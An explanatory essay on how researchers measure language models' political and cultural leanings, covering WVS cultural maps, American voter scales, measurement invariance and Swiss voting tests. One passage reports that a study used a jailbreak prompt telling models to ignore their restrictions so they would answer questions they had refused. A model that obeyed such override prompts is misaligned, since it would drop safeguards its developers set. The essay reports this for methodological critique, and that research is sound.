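The models differed from one another, however. According to Tunguz, OpenAI's GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 were almost identical, while DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek V4 Flash were at opposite ends of the traditional-secular axis, although the same company made both. Calling "DeepSeek" secular therefore means little without naming the version. Condensed concepts' *Measuring the social, ethical, and political values of different AI models* points out that a few models were also close to the English-speaking countries.

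Talkie, which its developers trained only on text from before 1931, was the only model outside the self-expression half. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week* describes it as much nearer the centre of the chart than the others. Why Evolution Is True's *More biases of AI models* (2026), a blog post with long extracts from The Economist's article, reports Talkie's answers that God is extremely important and that it is "very proud to be a citizen of Great Britain". Those answers bear on two of the five measures of traditional values, but Talkie still came out less traditional than the countries of Latin America and Africa.

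Talkie's position suggests that the text a model learns from affects the opinions it expresses. The comparison isn't controlled, because Talkie probably also differs from the leading models in size and later training. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) provides some indirect support. It compared models with WVS answers from different periods and found that the models matched contemporary opinion best.

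Grok is harder to place because accounts of it seem to conflict. Why Evolution Is True puts it lower on the traditional-secular axis than nearly all countries, and Tunguz also calls it traditional. Yet Il Post writes that none of the models reflects the values of Latin America or Africa, which are among the most traditional regions. Both can be right if Grok combines very traditional answers on one axis with strong self-expression on the other, a combination that few countries share. In that case, Grok would not represent the world's religious majority.

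### The same models among American voters

The Economist also gave the models questions from the VOTER Survey, a regular poll of American voters. It adapted a method by the political scientist Lee Drutman that scores each respondent separately on economic and social issues. It then compared the models with the 2020 electorate and concluded that in American terms the models are Democrats.

DeepSeek V3.2 was the only socially conservative model and the only one that didn't favour affirmative action for women and minorities. *Why Evolution Is True* still describes every model as much closer to Biden's voters than to Trump's. Both can be true if DeepSeek V3.2 was far enough left on economics to offset its social views.

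The Grok models were closer to the centre than the others on economics but just as liberal on social issues. Italy's Il Post nevertheless calls Grok 4.2 the most conservative model in the test, apparently because of its answers to a separate set of controversial questions. On those questions, only Grok denied that stricter gun control would make America safer. Grok also objected to teaching children that gender identity can differ from biological sex, while ChatGPT generally agreed with such teaching and Claude set out both sides without choosing one.

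Grok is traditional on the cultural map and socially liberal among American voters. These results are compatible because the map's traditional axis depends largely on religion, authority and national pride, whereas the American score uses issues that divide American voters, such as affirmative action. A churchgoing patriot who supports affirmative action and same-sex marriage would get the same two results.

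The overall results differ for a similar reason. On the world map, The Economist compared the models with national averages, which lie much closer together than individual people do. In the American test, it compared them with individual voters, whose views vary enough that most models were close to some of them. A secular Democrat who took the WVS might also fall outside the range of national averages, even though other Americans share that person's opinions. Most of the 25 models can therefore be unusual by the standard of national averages and still give answers that are fairly ordinary among Democrats.

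### Earlier studies: close to the West, not beyond it

Researchers had been comparing models' opinions with those of people in many countries for about three years before The Economist's test. They usually found that the models resembled people in Western countries.

Durmus and colleagues built a dataset called GlobalOpinionQA from 2,203 questions in Pew's international surveys and 353 from the WVS. In 2023 they found that Anthropic's model gave answers most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. The South American result doesn't fit well with The Economist's later map, where none of the models was near Latin America. The difference probably comes from the choice of questions. Pew's cover politics, the media, technology and many other topics, while half of the map's measures concern matters such as God, abortion and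 national pride. A model could agree with Latin Americans on most of Pew's topics and still be far from them on religion.

The model can also differ from the country it most resembles on individual questions. On a question about sex between unmarried adults, it gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 0.8%. About 31% of people chose that answer in both the United States, which the model most resembled overall, and Russia, which it resembled much less.

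Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Which Humans?*, treated a GPT model as one more country in the WVS. They sampled 1,000 answers per question from GPT-3.5 and compared them with human answers from 65 nations, according to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), a review of such studies. There were 94,278 human respondents, according to MacAndrew's interview with Atari, *AI may sound human...but whose values does it reflect?* (2026). The model's answers clustered with those of Western countries and were closest to those of Germany, Britain, Australia and New Zealand.

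Atari and colleagues found that the less WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) a society was, the less the model resembled its people, with a correlation of −0.70. This accounts for about half of the variation between societies (0.70 squared is 0.49), so the pattern is strong but has many exceptions. The researchers later repeated the analysis with newer models and with questions in Spanish, and Atari told MacAndrew that the results hardly changed. Atari advises people in the industry to be "allergic to the term human" and to say which humans a model resembles.

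Tao and colleagues were the first of these three teams to use the cultural map itself. They tested five versions of GPT, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released between May 2020 and May 2024. All five were near the English-speaking and Protestant European countries on the map. The researchers also told the models to answer as someone from a particular country. With the three newest versions, GPT-4, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o, this brought the answers closer to those of real people there for 71% to 81% of countries and territories, though it didn't remove the bias entirely.

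The Economist's test confirmed the direction of these results but found greater distances. The newer models' opinions may be more pronounced. Tao and colleagues' instruction to answer as an average human being could also explain part of the difference. Both tests included GPT-4o, so running it again with each set of instructions and plotting both results on one map would show how much the prompt matters.

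### American and Chinese models on the same questions

Nearly all of the early studies tested American models, so they couldn't show whether the models resembled Westerners because American companies built them or because of something common to all language models. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, compared ten American models with ten Chinese ones. They used the WVS question on homosexuality and 18 others that also ask, on a scale from 1 to 10, whether an action such as divorce, euthanasia or terrorism can be justified. The human answers came from 2,357 Americans and 2,808 Chinese people.

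The researchers put every question to each model 20 times and averaged the answers. They then standardised each person's and each model's 19 ratings separately, so that every set had an average of zero, and calculated the cosine similarity:

similarity = Σ(x × y) / √(Σx² × Σy²)

Here x is a person's standardised rating of an action and y is the model's. Because the standardised ratings average zero, the score equals an ordinary correlation and runs from −1 for opposite patterns to 1 for identical ones.

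The models' similarity to Chinese respondents was about 0.30 lower than their similarity to Americans. This gap was only about 0.03 smaller for Chinese models than for American ones, even though the Chinese government requires domestic models to embody socialist values. Writing the questions in Chinese or telling a model it was a Chinese national also narrowed the gap only slightly.

The WVS result is based on 15 of the 20 models. The other five, three American and two Chinese, always refused at least one question, such as the one about abortion. The researchers found the same pattern when they repeated part of the analysis with assigned nationalities, which made more models willing to answer.

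To see which questions mattered most, Haslett and colleagues removed them one at a time. Four removals had the largest effects:

- Removing homosexuality reduced the gap by about 10%.
- Removing corporal punishment reduced it by about 9%.
- Removing casual sex reduced it by about 7%.
- Removing the claiming of government benefits without entitlement reduced it by about 6%.

The models and the Americans were more accepting of homosexuality and casual sex than the Chinese respondents were, and less accepting of corporal punishment and benefit fraud. The models' resemblance to Americans therefore extends beyond sexual liberalism and includes a stricter view of cheating the state.

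The study shows that the models and Americans distinguish between the actions in a similar way, which is a narrower claim than the title's suggestion that the models think like Americans. It included no third country, so the models' pattern of ratings might match that of Swedes or Australians even better. It also can't show whether the models are more permissive than Americans, because standardising the ratings removes any difference in overall permissiveness. If a model rated every action two points more justifiable than a particular American did, the two would still get a perfect similarity score of 1.

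Haslett and colleagues can only speculate about the cause. About half of the text on the internet is in English, and Chinese developers may have trained some models on the output of American ones. Developers in both countries also train their models to be harmless, and what counts as harm may already reflect a liberal view. These explanations all predict The Economist's later finding that two newer models, Qwen 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, are close together, but none easily explains why two DeepSeek models ended up so far apart.

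### A benchmark of distance from each society

Bojić, Seychell and Čabarkapa (2025), in *Towards New Benchmark for AI Alignment & Sentiment Analysis*, propose measuring such distances routinely. Their article appeared in *Humanities and Social Sciences Communications* in April 2026. Researchers would select values from the WVS, question AI systems about them in a standard way with several types of prompt, and compare the answers with those of people in different countries. They would repeat this continuously so that regulators could see whether models were drifting away from a particular society.

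The article's own experiment measured attitudes toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match human abilities across many fields. Seven models and three groups of people answered 39 questions on a scale from 1 to 5, where higher scores meant a more favourable attitude. The models' averages ranged from 3.32 to 4.12, with GPT-4 the most favourable, while the people averaged 2.97. All seven models were more enthusiastic about AGI than the people were on average, but this isn't evidence about their moral or political values.

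One of the researchers acknowledges in *Toward a Benchmark of How AI Values Diverge From Human Values* that the benchmark, now called SAIA, isn't fully operational. He wants regulators to be able to ask companies whether their systems match the values of specific countries. On many questions, a model with one set of default answers could not pass in every country. An answer on homosexuality that matched Swedish opinion would fail in Nigeria, and an answer halfway between the two would fit neither country well. The benchmark would be more useful for showing where a model is unusual than for certifying that it is aligned with everybody.

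### When is an unusual opinion radical?

There is good evidence that the models are far from the average, at least on religion and sexuality, if we assume that people in different countries understand the survey questions in the same way. People sometimes conclude from this that the models are radical, but that claim needs more evidence.

A model can lie beyond a country's average on the map and still agree with many of its people. Suppose an axis consisted of five yes-or-no questions, and 80% of a country's people gave the self-expression answer to each. The country's average would be four such answers, so a model that gave all five would lie beyond it. But if the answers to the five questions were unrelated, 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of the people would also give all five. In a second country, where only 30% gave the self-expression answer to each question, the share would be 0.3⁵, or about one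 person in 400. Real answers tend to go together, which would raise both figures, but the model would still share its answers with a large minority in the first country and hardly anyone in the second.

The example also shows why a position beyond Sweden is less remarkable than it sounds. The model that gave all five answers went past the country's average only because it gave the majority answer to every question, while the average also includes the people who disagree. In principle, a model could end up beyond Sweden by repeating the most common Swedish answers.

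The models' opinions may still be unusual, because a combination of views can be rare even when each view is popular. If 60% of people held each of ten unrelated opinions, only 0.6% would hold all ten. A model that gives the liberal answer with near certainty on every question may therefore resemble few real people, including few liberals. An average can also reveal little about individuals. On a questionnaire of 36 statements about moral concerns such as care, loyalty and authority, Haslett and colleagues found that the average Chinese answers were slightly more similar to individual Americans' answers than to individual Chinese people's.

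Researchers could measure rarity directly by placing every WVS respondent on the map and counting how many lie at least as far out as each model. This would need no new survey, because the formula already gives each respondent a position. It would also help address the problem that the map gives Iceland and India one point each, while The Economist's title is about most people rather than most countries. China, for example, is fairly secular and has a very large population, so weighting countries by population would probably make the models' secular answers look less unusual than the map suggests.

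"Radical" can also mean that an opinion would overturn existing institutions, however many people hold it. In that sense, distance from public opinion is a poor measure of how radical a view is. The model that Durmus and colleagues tested was very far from Russian opinion when it ranked democracy above a strong economy. Few people would call that answer radical, even if acting on it in Russia would require enormous change. Similarly, the view that homosexuality can be justified would conflict with the law in some countries but be consistent with it in others.

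None of the ten measures on the cultural map concerns taxes, welfare or public ownership. The survival axis refers to economic security, but people who worry about prices and jobs may want either more redistribution or less. A model could therefore move towards Sweden on the map and still answer that the gap between rich and poor is a very big problem, a view that most Nigerians hold and most Swedes don't.

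The Economist's American test did measure economic views, and the models differed on them. They agreed with one another about same-sex marriage, but when asked whether the very rich usually deserve their success, Grok mostly agreed, ChatGPT partly agreed, Claude partly disagreed and DeepSeek disagreed outright. The test compared the models only with Americans. To find out whether they are also to the left of most of the world on economics, researchers would have to compare their answers with those of people in each country on the WVS questions about incomes, ownership and the role of government.

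## Whether left and right mean the same thing in different countries

Left and right meant different things in different central European countries in 2006, but the claim that language models lean left in every country assumes that they mean the same thing everywhere. *Separating Left from Right in Eastern Europe* (Lindqvist, 2020) describes how experts rated the region's parties for the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, the project behind the party map of three parliaments. In Hungary, the left-wing parties were more socially progressive and friendlier to free markets than the right-wing ones. In the Czech Republic, the left-wing parties were more socially conservative than the right-wing ones and further left on economics. A model that supported both gay rights and free markets would have been on the left in Hungary and on the right in the Czech Republic.

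Most of the party comparisons that found a left lean in several countries come from western Europe, where parties that favour redistribution usually favour social liberalism too. A model whose answers favour both will come out on the left in all of those countries. The same test in a country like the Czech Republic of 2006 would be more informative, because the model's answers would match one party on economics and its opponent on social questions.

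### What voters have in mind

*Anchoring Vignettes as a Diagnostic Tool for Cross-National (in)Comparability of Survey Measures* (Lin and Lee, 2023) gives three reasons why people's self-reported left-right positions may not be comparable between countries. People may choose a position out of loyalty to a party or social class, without thinking of policy. They may think of different policy issues, such as wages in one country and immigration in another. Or they may agree on what left means but use the scale differently, so that a 4 in one country means the same as a 2 in another.

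In *Is the left-right scale a valid measure of ideology?*, Bauer, Barberá and colleagues used open-ended questions to ask people what "left" and "right" mean to them, and they warn that these associations can bias the positions people choose on the scale. The Comparative Study of Electoral Systems asks voters in many countries to place themselves between 0 and 10. Some say they can't, or that they have never heard of the scale, as Hanretty notes in *How many people, in which countries, can use the left-right scale?*, so a national average leaves them out.

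Splitting left and right into an economic and a social dimension helps, but the two dimensions don't mean the same thing everywhere either. Gidron and Tichelbaecker asked people in ten Western democracies open-ended questions about both dimensions. The meanings people gave them differed by country, by demographic group, and between people on the left and on the right.

### Where social and economic conservatism go together

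*Are Cultural and Economic Conservatism Positively Correlated?* (Malka, Lelkes and Soto, 2019) is the largest test of whether social and economic conservatism go together. Malka, Lelkes and Soto used WVS answers from 325,802 people in 99 countries between 1989 and 2014. They had three measures of social conservatism, based on views about abortion and homosexuality, immigration, and women's place in the workforce. Their two measures of economic conservatism were based on views about welfare and inequality, and about private or state ownership of business. They calculated the correlation for each of the six pairs of one social and one economic measure, within every country that had the data.

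The average correlation was small and negative for all six pairs. Each range in the table gives the lowest and highest share of countries among the pairs.

| Countries | Social and economic conservatism go together | Social conservatism goes with left-wing economics |
|---|---|---|
| All | 7.4–20.8% | 34.0–58.0% |
| Post-communist | 0.0–7.4% | 51.9–84.0% |
| Others | 10.0–27.5% | 22.5–46.4% |

(The remaining countries had no statistically significant correlation.)

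For most people, views on social issues and views on welfare are nearly separate. Social conservatives are slightly more likely to support welfare, the reverse of the American pattern. But the correlations are too weak to show that most of the world has a reversed left-right scale, and a person's view of homosexuality is a poor guide to their view of welfare. When Malka and colleagues controlled for age, sex, education and income, the link between welfare views and two of the three social measures practically disappeared.

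The American combination appeared mainly among people who follow politics closely in developed countries with relatively liberal sexual morals, and even there the link was weak or absent. Malka and colleagues suggest that politicians and news media teach attentive citizens which views belong to which side, but that poverty and a strong need for security work against this by attracting people to both traditional morals and economic protection by the state. The survey data fit the second part of this explanation, since people with more education and income were more liberal on social questions and further right on economic ones.

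Many people who write about the politics of chatbots are citizens of rich, liberal countries who follow politics closely, so the package of views they call progressive may seem more natural to them than to most people.

### An Algerian on an American scale

In a 2013 survey of 1,200 Algerians, which Malka and colleagues include in their data, the average respondent was very conservative on sexual morality but slightly left of the midpoint on both economic measures. Their scores run from 0 (left) to 1 (right). Studies of models often use a scale with a party at each end instead, for example from −2 for the most Republican answer to +2 for the most Democratic one. If we treat the left end as Democratic, the conversion is

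two-party score = 2 − 4 × average

| Subject | Average Algerian, 0 to 1 | Two-party score |
|---|---|---|
| Abortion and homosexuality | 0.850 | −1.40 |
| Women in the workforce | 0.699 | −0.80 |
| Welfare and inequality | 0.449 | +0.20 |
| Ownership of business | 0.445 | +0.22 |
| All four | 0.611 | −0.44 |

The average Algerian scores as a mild Republican. A model that gave the same answers would get the same label, and a reader would probably assume its answers favored lower taxes and less welfare. The label also depends on the mix of questions. The two social scores average −1.10 and the two economic ones +0.21, so the Algerian would be labeled a Democrat only if economic questions made up more than about 84% of the test.

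Stronger views can cancel out completely, as they may have on the map of three parliaments. A model that gave the most conservative answer to both social questions and the most left-wing answer to both economic ones would average zero, the same as a model that gave the middle answer to every question.

The conversion is rather generous to the American scale because it counts support for state ownership as Democratic, though Democrats don't campaign for it. The Algerian case also isn't very stable, since in 2002 Algerians were to the right of the midpoint on both economic measures.

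### American questions for models from four regions

Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Political Bias in Large Language Models*, used a two-party scale of this sort on 43 models from the United States, China, Europe and the Middle East. They took 42 questions from the American National Election Studies and Pew Research Center, and named the United States in the prompts. They scored four "highly polarized" topics (the presidential race, immigration, abortion, and which party handles various problems better) from −2 to +2, with higher scores for Democratic answers. They scored five other topics, including climate change and foreign policy, from 1 to 5. Taxes and welfare were not among the nine topics, so the Algerian's economic views would hardly have counted.

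Before the 2024 presidential election, 26 of the 43 models chose the Democratic candidate more often than Donald Trump, and five chose Trump more often. Two of those five, Gemma 2 9B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, chose Trump every time, although other Google models preferred the Democrat. The models were more divided on abortion, with one group giving clearly Republican answers and 14 models giving the Democratic answer every time.

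Yang and colleagues classified even their factual questions by political party. To test for misinformation, they asked the models to pick the true statement from each of five pairs, and they noted that the true statement favoured Republicans in three pairs and Democrats in two. That classification would mean little to someone outside the United States.

Many models refused to answer at first, so the researchers repeated the failed questions with a jailbreak, a prompt that tells the model to ignore its usual restrictions. This raised Llama 3.1 70B's response rate from 49% to 98%, so about half of its recorded opinions were given under the jailbreak and may not match what ordinary users see.

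The regional comparison shows most clearly how the yardstick affects the conclusion. On the polarised topics, American models were closer than Chinese and European ones to the midpoint between two American parties, which Yang and colleagues read as a sign of "better political alignment". But a European model that shares the opinions of most Europeans on abortion would lie well to one side of that midpoint, and moving towards it would take the model further from its own public. The Middle Eastern models, from the Falcon family, had the highest or lowest regional score on seven of the nine topics. The researchers suspect that Falcon's developers had not fully aligned it for political topics. They may be right, but we can't tell from answers to an American questionnaire whether a model is unfinished or has a different outlook.

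Naming the United States in the prompt was a reasonable way to make the questions clear, but it means the scores describe what a Chinese or French model says about American politics. The model's answers about China or France could be quite different.

*Beyond partisan leaning* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the journal version, places the models on two axes and finds most of them on the left or centre-left. One axis is the partisan scale, and the other measures how much a model engages with less polarised issues. Neither axis separates economic from social views, so the second doesn't help distinguish an economically left-wing conservative from a moderate.

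### When social conservatism counts as authoritarian

Tests with a separate social axis have their own labelling problem. On the Political Compass, that axis runs from libertarian to authoritarian. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave 26 models this test and two similar ones, ten times each. One of the others, SapplyValues, has separate axes for state power and cultural progressivism.

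The Political Compass's social scores had a correlation of only 0.05 with SapplyValues' authority scores, although the two should rise and fall together if the Compass measures authoritarianism. Their correlation with cultural progressivism was −0.64. A model that the Compass places towards the authoritarian end is therefore likely to be culturally traditional, whether or not its answers favour a powerful state. A model whose answers were devout and opposed both abortion and police surveillance could easily be mislabelled as authoritarian.

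The near-zero correlation is partly due to which models were tested. About 96% of them were in the Compass's left-libertarian quarter, and correlations tend to shrink when the members of a sample are similar. A sample that included supporters of dictatorship might show a clearer link with authority. Even the two tests' economic axes agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.55, so a model's economic position also depends on which questionnaire is used.

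Sakhawat and colleagues work in Bangladesh, but their study also used American standards. They asked the models to rate the slant of about 1,000 English-language news articles and compared the ratings with labels from Ground News, an aggregator that relies on American raters such as AllSides and Ad Fontes Media. The models often rated centrist articles as left-leaning, although models that are themselves on the left would be expected to see neutral articles as right-wing. A model's answers to a questionnaire evidently don't show where it places the centre when it judges other people's writing.

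### Measurement invariance

A question can fail to travel even when it never mentions left or right. Survey researchers often assume that a person's answer depends on an underlying attitude, which nobody can observe directly:

answer = intercept + loading × attitude + error

The loading is how strongly the answer responds to the attitude. The intercept is the answer that someone with an attitude of zero would give, apart from random error. Measurement invariance is the condition that the question works in the same way in every country, and it comes in three levels:

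- Configural invariance means that the same questions go together to measure the same attitude in every country.
- Metric invariance means that the loadings are equal too, so researchers can compare how attitudes vary and how they relate to one another.
- Scalar invariance means that the intercepts are also equal, and only then can researchers compare national averages.

Suppose the people of two countries are equally tolerant, with an attitude of 2, and the loading is 2 in both. If the intercept is 1 in one country and 3 in the other, their average answers will be 5 and 7. A model that answers 6 will look more tolerant than the first public and less tolerant than the second, even though the two publics are equally tolerant. Any claim that a model is more liberal than the average person in one country and less liberal than the average in another therefore assumes scalar invariance. Sokolov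 (2021), in *Comparability of Formative Measures*, says that this condition rarely holds in practice, and that equal loadings and intercepts wouldn't prove that people understand the concept in the same way.

Alemán and Woods (2016), in *Value Orientations From the World Values Survey*, tested the value scales that researchers build from WVS answers, including the two axes of the cultural map. They found little evidence that traditional-secular values or survival and self-expression values exist as coherent attitudes. A newer pair of scales by Christian Welzel did better but still measured people's values imperfectly. All the scales seemed very comparable only among a small number of advanced post-industrial democracies. Elsewhere, according to Wightman and colleagues' summary of the finding, the scales lack even configural and metric invariance.

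This is a problem for anyone who uses the map to judge language models. A model's distance from Sweden or Germany is fairly meaningful, but its distance from Nigeria or Pakistan, where the models look most unusual, is much less so. The finding that models are more liberal on sexuality than most people is more reliable, because it doesn't depend on the map. When 96% of Nigerians call homosexuality unacceptable, it is hard to believe that they are just using the answer options differently from Swedes. Views on abortion and similar personal choices can also apparently be compared across countries under a less strict version of the test.

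Welzel and Inglehart, who designed the map, reject the standard behind the criticism. In *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* (2016), they argue that individuals' answers to a set of questions can correlate poorly with one another even when the scale built from them correlates strongly with other facts about countries. They want researchers to judge a scale by those country-level correlations.

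That is a reasonable defence of using the map to study countries. It is less convincing for a language model, which has no population, institutions or economic history to link its score with. The score rests only on the model's ten answers, and Alemán and Woods doubt that such answers form a coherent attitude.

Researchers can also choose questions whose answers are more comparable across countries. Wightman and colleagues point to 21 questions about personal values in the European Social Survey, for which earlier work found stronger evidence of comparability. Each question describes a fictional person, and respondents say how similar they are to that person. However, the survey reaches few of the world's most traditional societies.

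### Putting judgments on a common scale

Political scientists use anchoring vignettes to partly correct for differences in how people use the same scale. Each vignette describes an imaginary person or party, which every respondent places on the scale. Because the description is identical everywhere, any difference in placement must come from the respondents.

de la Cerda, Bakker and colleagues (2023), in *A global scale of economic left-right party positions*, used three imaginary parties to compare expert ratings of 428 real ones in 47 countries. One party wanted steeply progressive taxes and a strong role for government, one wanted small government and privatisation, and the third combined a market economy with welfare. Every expert put them in the right order. But American experts placed the middle party considerably further left than experts elsewhere did, and Scandinavian experts placed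 the small-government party further right.

To correct for such differences, the researchers used Aldrich–McKelvey scaling, which assumes that

rating = shift + stretch × true position

Each expert has their own shift and stretch. Suppose the true positions of the three imaginary parties are 2, 5 and 8. One expert rates them 1, 4 and 7, which gives a shift of −1 and a stretch of 1. Another avoids the ends of the scale and rates them 3.5, 5 and 6.5, which gives a shift of 2.5 and a stretch of 0.5. If each expert then gives a real party a 6, its true position is 7 in both cases, since 6 + 1 = 7 and (6 − 2.5) / 0.5 = 7. In practice, the true positions are also unknown, so the researchers estimated them together with the shifts and stretches, using a Bayesian version of the method.

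They found no important systematic bias by region or country and concluded that the economic left-right scale "travels well across the globe". This is evidence against the strongest form of the sceptical view, at least for experts thinking about economics.

Ordinary voters do nearly as well in western Europe. Lin and Lee asked about 2,000 people in each of nine countries to place three imaginary parties, and calculated

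R = country variance / (country variance + party variance)

Party variance is how much the average placements differ between the three descriptions, and country variance is how much the placements of the same description differ between countries. R was 0.11. For comparison, R was about 0.9 for an older survey in China and Mexico that asked whether people felt they had a say in government, a question whose answers clearly weren't comparable. Poles and Hungarians used the scale very differently from people in the other seven countries.

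However, Lin and Lee described parties that were consistently left-wing or right-wing on every issue, from redistribution to cultural diversity. Respondents were therefore given a definition of left and right before the study tested how they used the numbers. The result can't show where a German or a Spaniard would put a party that combines high taxes with traditional morals.

The meaning of cultural descriptions also seems to vary more between countries. Interviewers telephoned 30,000 people in 30 European countries and described two people, one with left-wing cultural views and one with right-wing cultural views. Their average placements on the left-right scale differed significantly between countries, as did the distance between them and even which of the two was placed further left.

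The same remedy would suit studies in which one model grades another's political slant. The grader could first place a few imaginary parties on the left-right scale, which would show where it puts the centre and how much of the scale it uses. Researchers could then correct its grades in the same way as an expert's.

This kind of correction can't fix an average that mixes abortion with taxes. The simplest solution is to report each issue separately and name the population in each comparison. The Algerian would then be much more conservative than American Democrats on homosexuality and slightly left of the midpoint on welfare, with no need for an overall label of left or right. The drawback is that a study of 40 issues would have 40 results, and newspapers will still want a single result to report.

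### Other ways to describe a model's politics

In *Democratic or Authoritarian?*, Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues (2025) replace the left-right scale with one that runs from democratic to authoritarian. They argue that left and right describe disagreements within a democracy, whereas the more basic question in much of the world is how leaders gain and hold power. They tested eight models on this scale in English and Mandarin.

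The first test was the F-scale, a set of 30 statements that psychologists devised in 1950 to detect authoritarian personalities. Most models disagreed with the statements on average, though less firmly in Mandarin. But one of the statements is that obedience and respect for authority are the most important virtues children should learn. Many religious parents who vote in free elections would agree with it, so the F-scale could cause the same confusion as the Political Compass.

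Their second measure avoids this problem. They asked each model 39 survey-style questions about the current leaders of 197 countries and averaged the answers into a score from −1 to +1. They used an independent classification of political systems to decide which leaders counted as authoritarian. In English, every model rated democratic leaders higher, but the gaps were modest. GPT-4o's average score was 0.12 for democratic leaders and −0.03 for authoritarian ones. In Mandarin, all eight models rated authoritarian leaders more favourably than they had in English, and the gap between the two groups narrowed in six of them.

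In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) studied 19 models without choosing an axis in advance. They asked the models to describe 3,991 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. In a new conversation, each model was then given its own description and rated how positive the writer seemed about the person. The first request resembles an ordinary question to a chatbot, so it is less obviously a political test than a questionnaire is.

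The researchers tagged the figures with the causes they supported or opposed, and looked for the combinations of tags on which the models differed most. The main axis ran from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism and accounted for 55% of the variation. Models from Arab countries were at the nationalist end, and Google's Gemini was towards the progressive end. A second axis ran from criticism of China to support for a free-market world with several great powers, and accounted for 11%. The main axis thus resembles the social half of the left-right scale, but neither axis is simply about taxes and welfare.

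This method is also limited because its tags come from the coding scheme for party manifestos behind the RILE index, so they already include some of the vocabulary of left and right. The study also compares the models only with one another, so it can show that Gemini is more progressive than an Arab model, but not whether either is more progressive than Egyptians or Americans.

### Why left and right remain useful

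The left-right scale is still quite informative about politics within a single country. Lindqvist quotes the psychologist John Jost, who called it "the single most useful and parsimonious way to classify political attitudes". Parties also tend to fit the scale better than voters do. A voter may want less immigration and more feminism, but a party that is economically left-wing is usually socially left-wing too, particularly in western Europe. Comparing a model with Norway's parties, for example, is therefore more reliable than comparing it with the opinions of all Norwegians.

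Left and right may even share a common meaning behind the differences between countries. Lindqvist tested the idea that the left is the side that wants more equality, using European Social Survey answers from 27 countries in 2008 and 2016. The test covered inequality between rich and poor, men and women, heterosexual and homosexual people, and the majority and immigrants or ethnic minorities. In both eastern and western Europe, people who wanted more equality placed themselves further left. In most countries, this pattern appeared mainly for economic inequality or for immigration.

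Earlier research had found such a link only in western Europe, but it had used a general question about equal treatment and opportunity. Lindqvist's approach allows a different inequality to matter in each country, which makes the theory fit better but less useful for labelling a model. If left means higher wages in one country and more open borders in another, a model that favours only higher wages will be on the left in the first country but not in the second.

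A local label can work well if it comes with the names of the parties. Norwegian readers learn something definite when they read that a chatbot's votes match those of the Red Party and the Socialist Left. If a report says only that chatbots lean left, a Polish reader can't tell whether the test was about pensions or abortion.

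## Whether the population or the test changes the label

The studies that label language models left-wing, centrist or unusually secular rarely use the same questions. The questions cover topics such as the electoral college in tests against American voters, dental subsidies in the Swedish test, and God in the cultural map. The prompts, answer options and languages differ too. So two studies may label a model differently because they compared it with different people or because the model gave different answers. Even The Economist, which compared the same 25 models with two populations, used a separate set of questions for each.

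### One set of answers, several populations

If a model's answer and a population's average are numbers on the same scale, then

gap = model's answer − population's average

and the difference between two studies is

change in gap = change in model's answer − change in population's average

Suppose American researchers give a model the 1-to-10 question on homosexuality in English and get an 8. Polish researchers give the model the same question in Polish and get a 6. The survey averages are about 6.5 for Americans and 3.6 for Poles.

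| Model's answer | Compared with Americans (6.5) | Compared with Poles (3.6) |
|---|---|---|
| In English: 8 | +1.5 | +4.4 |
| In Polish: 6 | −0.5 | +2.4 |

The model gave a more conservative answer in Polish, but a reader of both studies would conclude that it is more progressive in Poland, because the American study would report +1.5 and the Polish one +2.4. The Polish score is higher because Polish opinion is more conservative than American opinion by a wider margin than the model's answers differ. The two studies report opposite corners of the table, so both the answer and the population change between them. To separate the two effects, a reader can compare cells within a column, where only the answer changes, or within a row, where only the population does.

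*Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity* (Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2026) asked GPT-4o mini whether actions such as divorce or tax evasion can be justified, using the wording and languages of the WVS and its European sister study. It then compared the model's answers in each country's languages with the answers of that country's respondents. The two matched best in English-speaking and western European countries. But both the language and the population change from one country to the next, so the match alone doesn't show which of them matters.

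Vicario and colleagues also found that the model's answers on homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex varied much less than those of the real populations and stayed close to Western values. Most of the variation in the gap on these subjects must therefore come from the populations. However, the paper also describes the model as more restrictive on these subjects than people outside the West, which is hard to reconcile with answers close to Western values, because Western publics are generally more permissive. Vicario and colleagues could separate the two effects fully by scoring the model's existing answers in every language against every country.

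Scoring one set of recorded answers against several populations isolates the effect of the population. For example, Durmus and colleagues asked a model to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy. The model's probability of choosing the economy was about 40 percentage points below the share of Americans who chose it, 48 below the share of Turks and 82 below the share of Russians.

For such a comparison, every population must have answered the same question in the same form. This rules out most voting advice applications, because their designers write the statements for one country's election. Researchers also need to publish each of the model's answers, with the exact prompt and language, and not just a total score. Others can then add another population, even after the company has retired the model. However, questions suitable for 60 countries tend to be general, and may miss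 what people in any one of them are arguing about.

### One country, two tests

Barmettler ran the opposite experiment in Switzerland, keeping the country the same and changing the test. Six main parties there fall in a clear order from left to right: the Social Democrats, the Greens, the Green Liberals, the Centre, the Liberals and the People's Party.

The first test was the 2023 questionnaire of Smartvote, a Swiss voting advice application. It has 75 questions, such as whether Switzerland should introduce a national minimum wage. Eight involve dividing up a budget, so Barmettler left them out, which removed some of the fiscal questions on which left and right differ most. The other 67 offer four answers, which Smartvote scores as 100 (yes), 75 (rather yes), 25 (rather no) and 0 (no). The comparison group was 184 elected members of the National Council, the lower house of parliament, who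 had filled in the same questionnaire.

All 66 models in the analysis were left of parliament's centre. Among 19 leading models, agreement between pairs averaged 92.3%, compared with 88.6% for two politicians from the same party. Neither a model's country of origin nor whether its weights were public predicted its position.

Even on this one test, a newspaper could call the same answers centrist or left-wing, depending on the measure. On a map of the politicians' answers, the average model is nearest to the Green Liberals and the Centre. On agreement scores, the models generally match the Social Democrats and Greens best and the People's Party worst, although many agree most with the Green Liberals.

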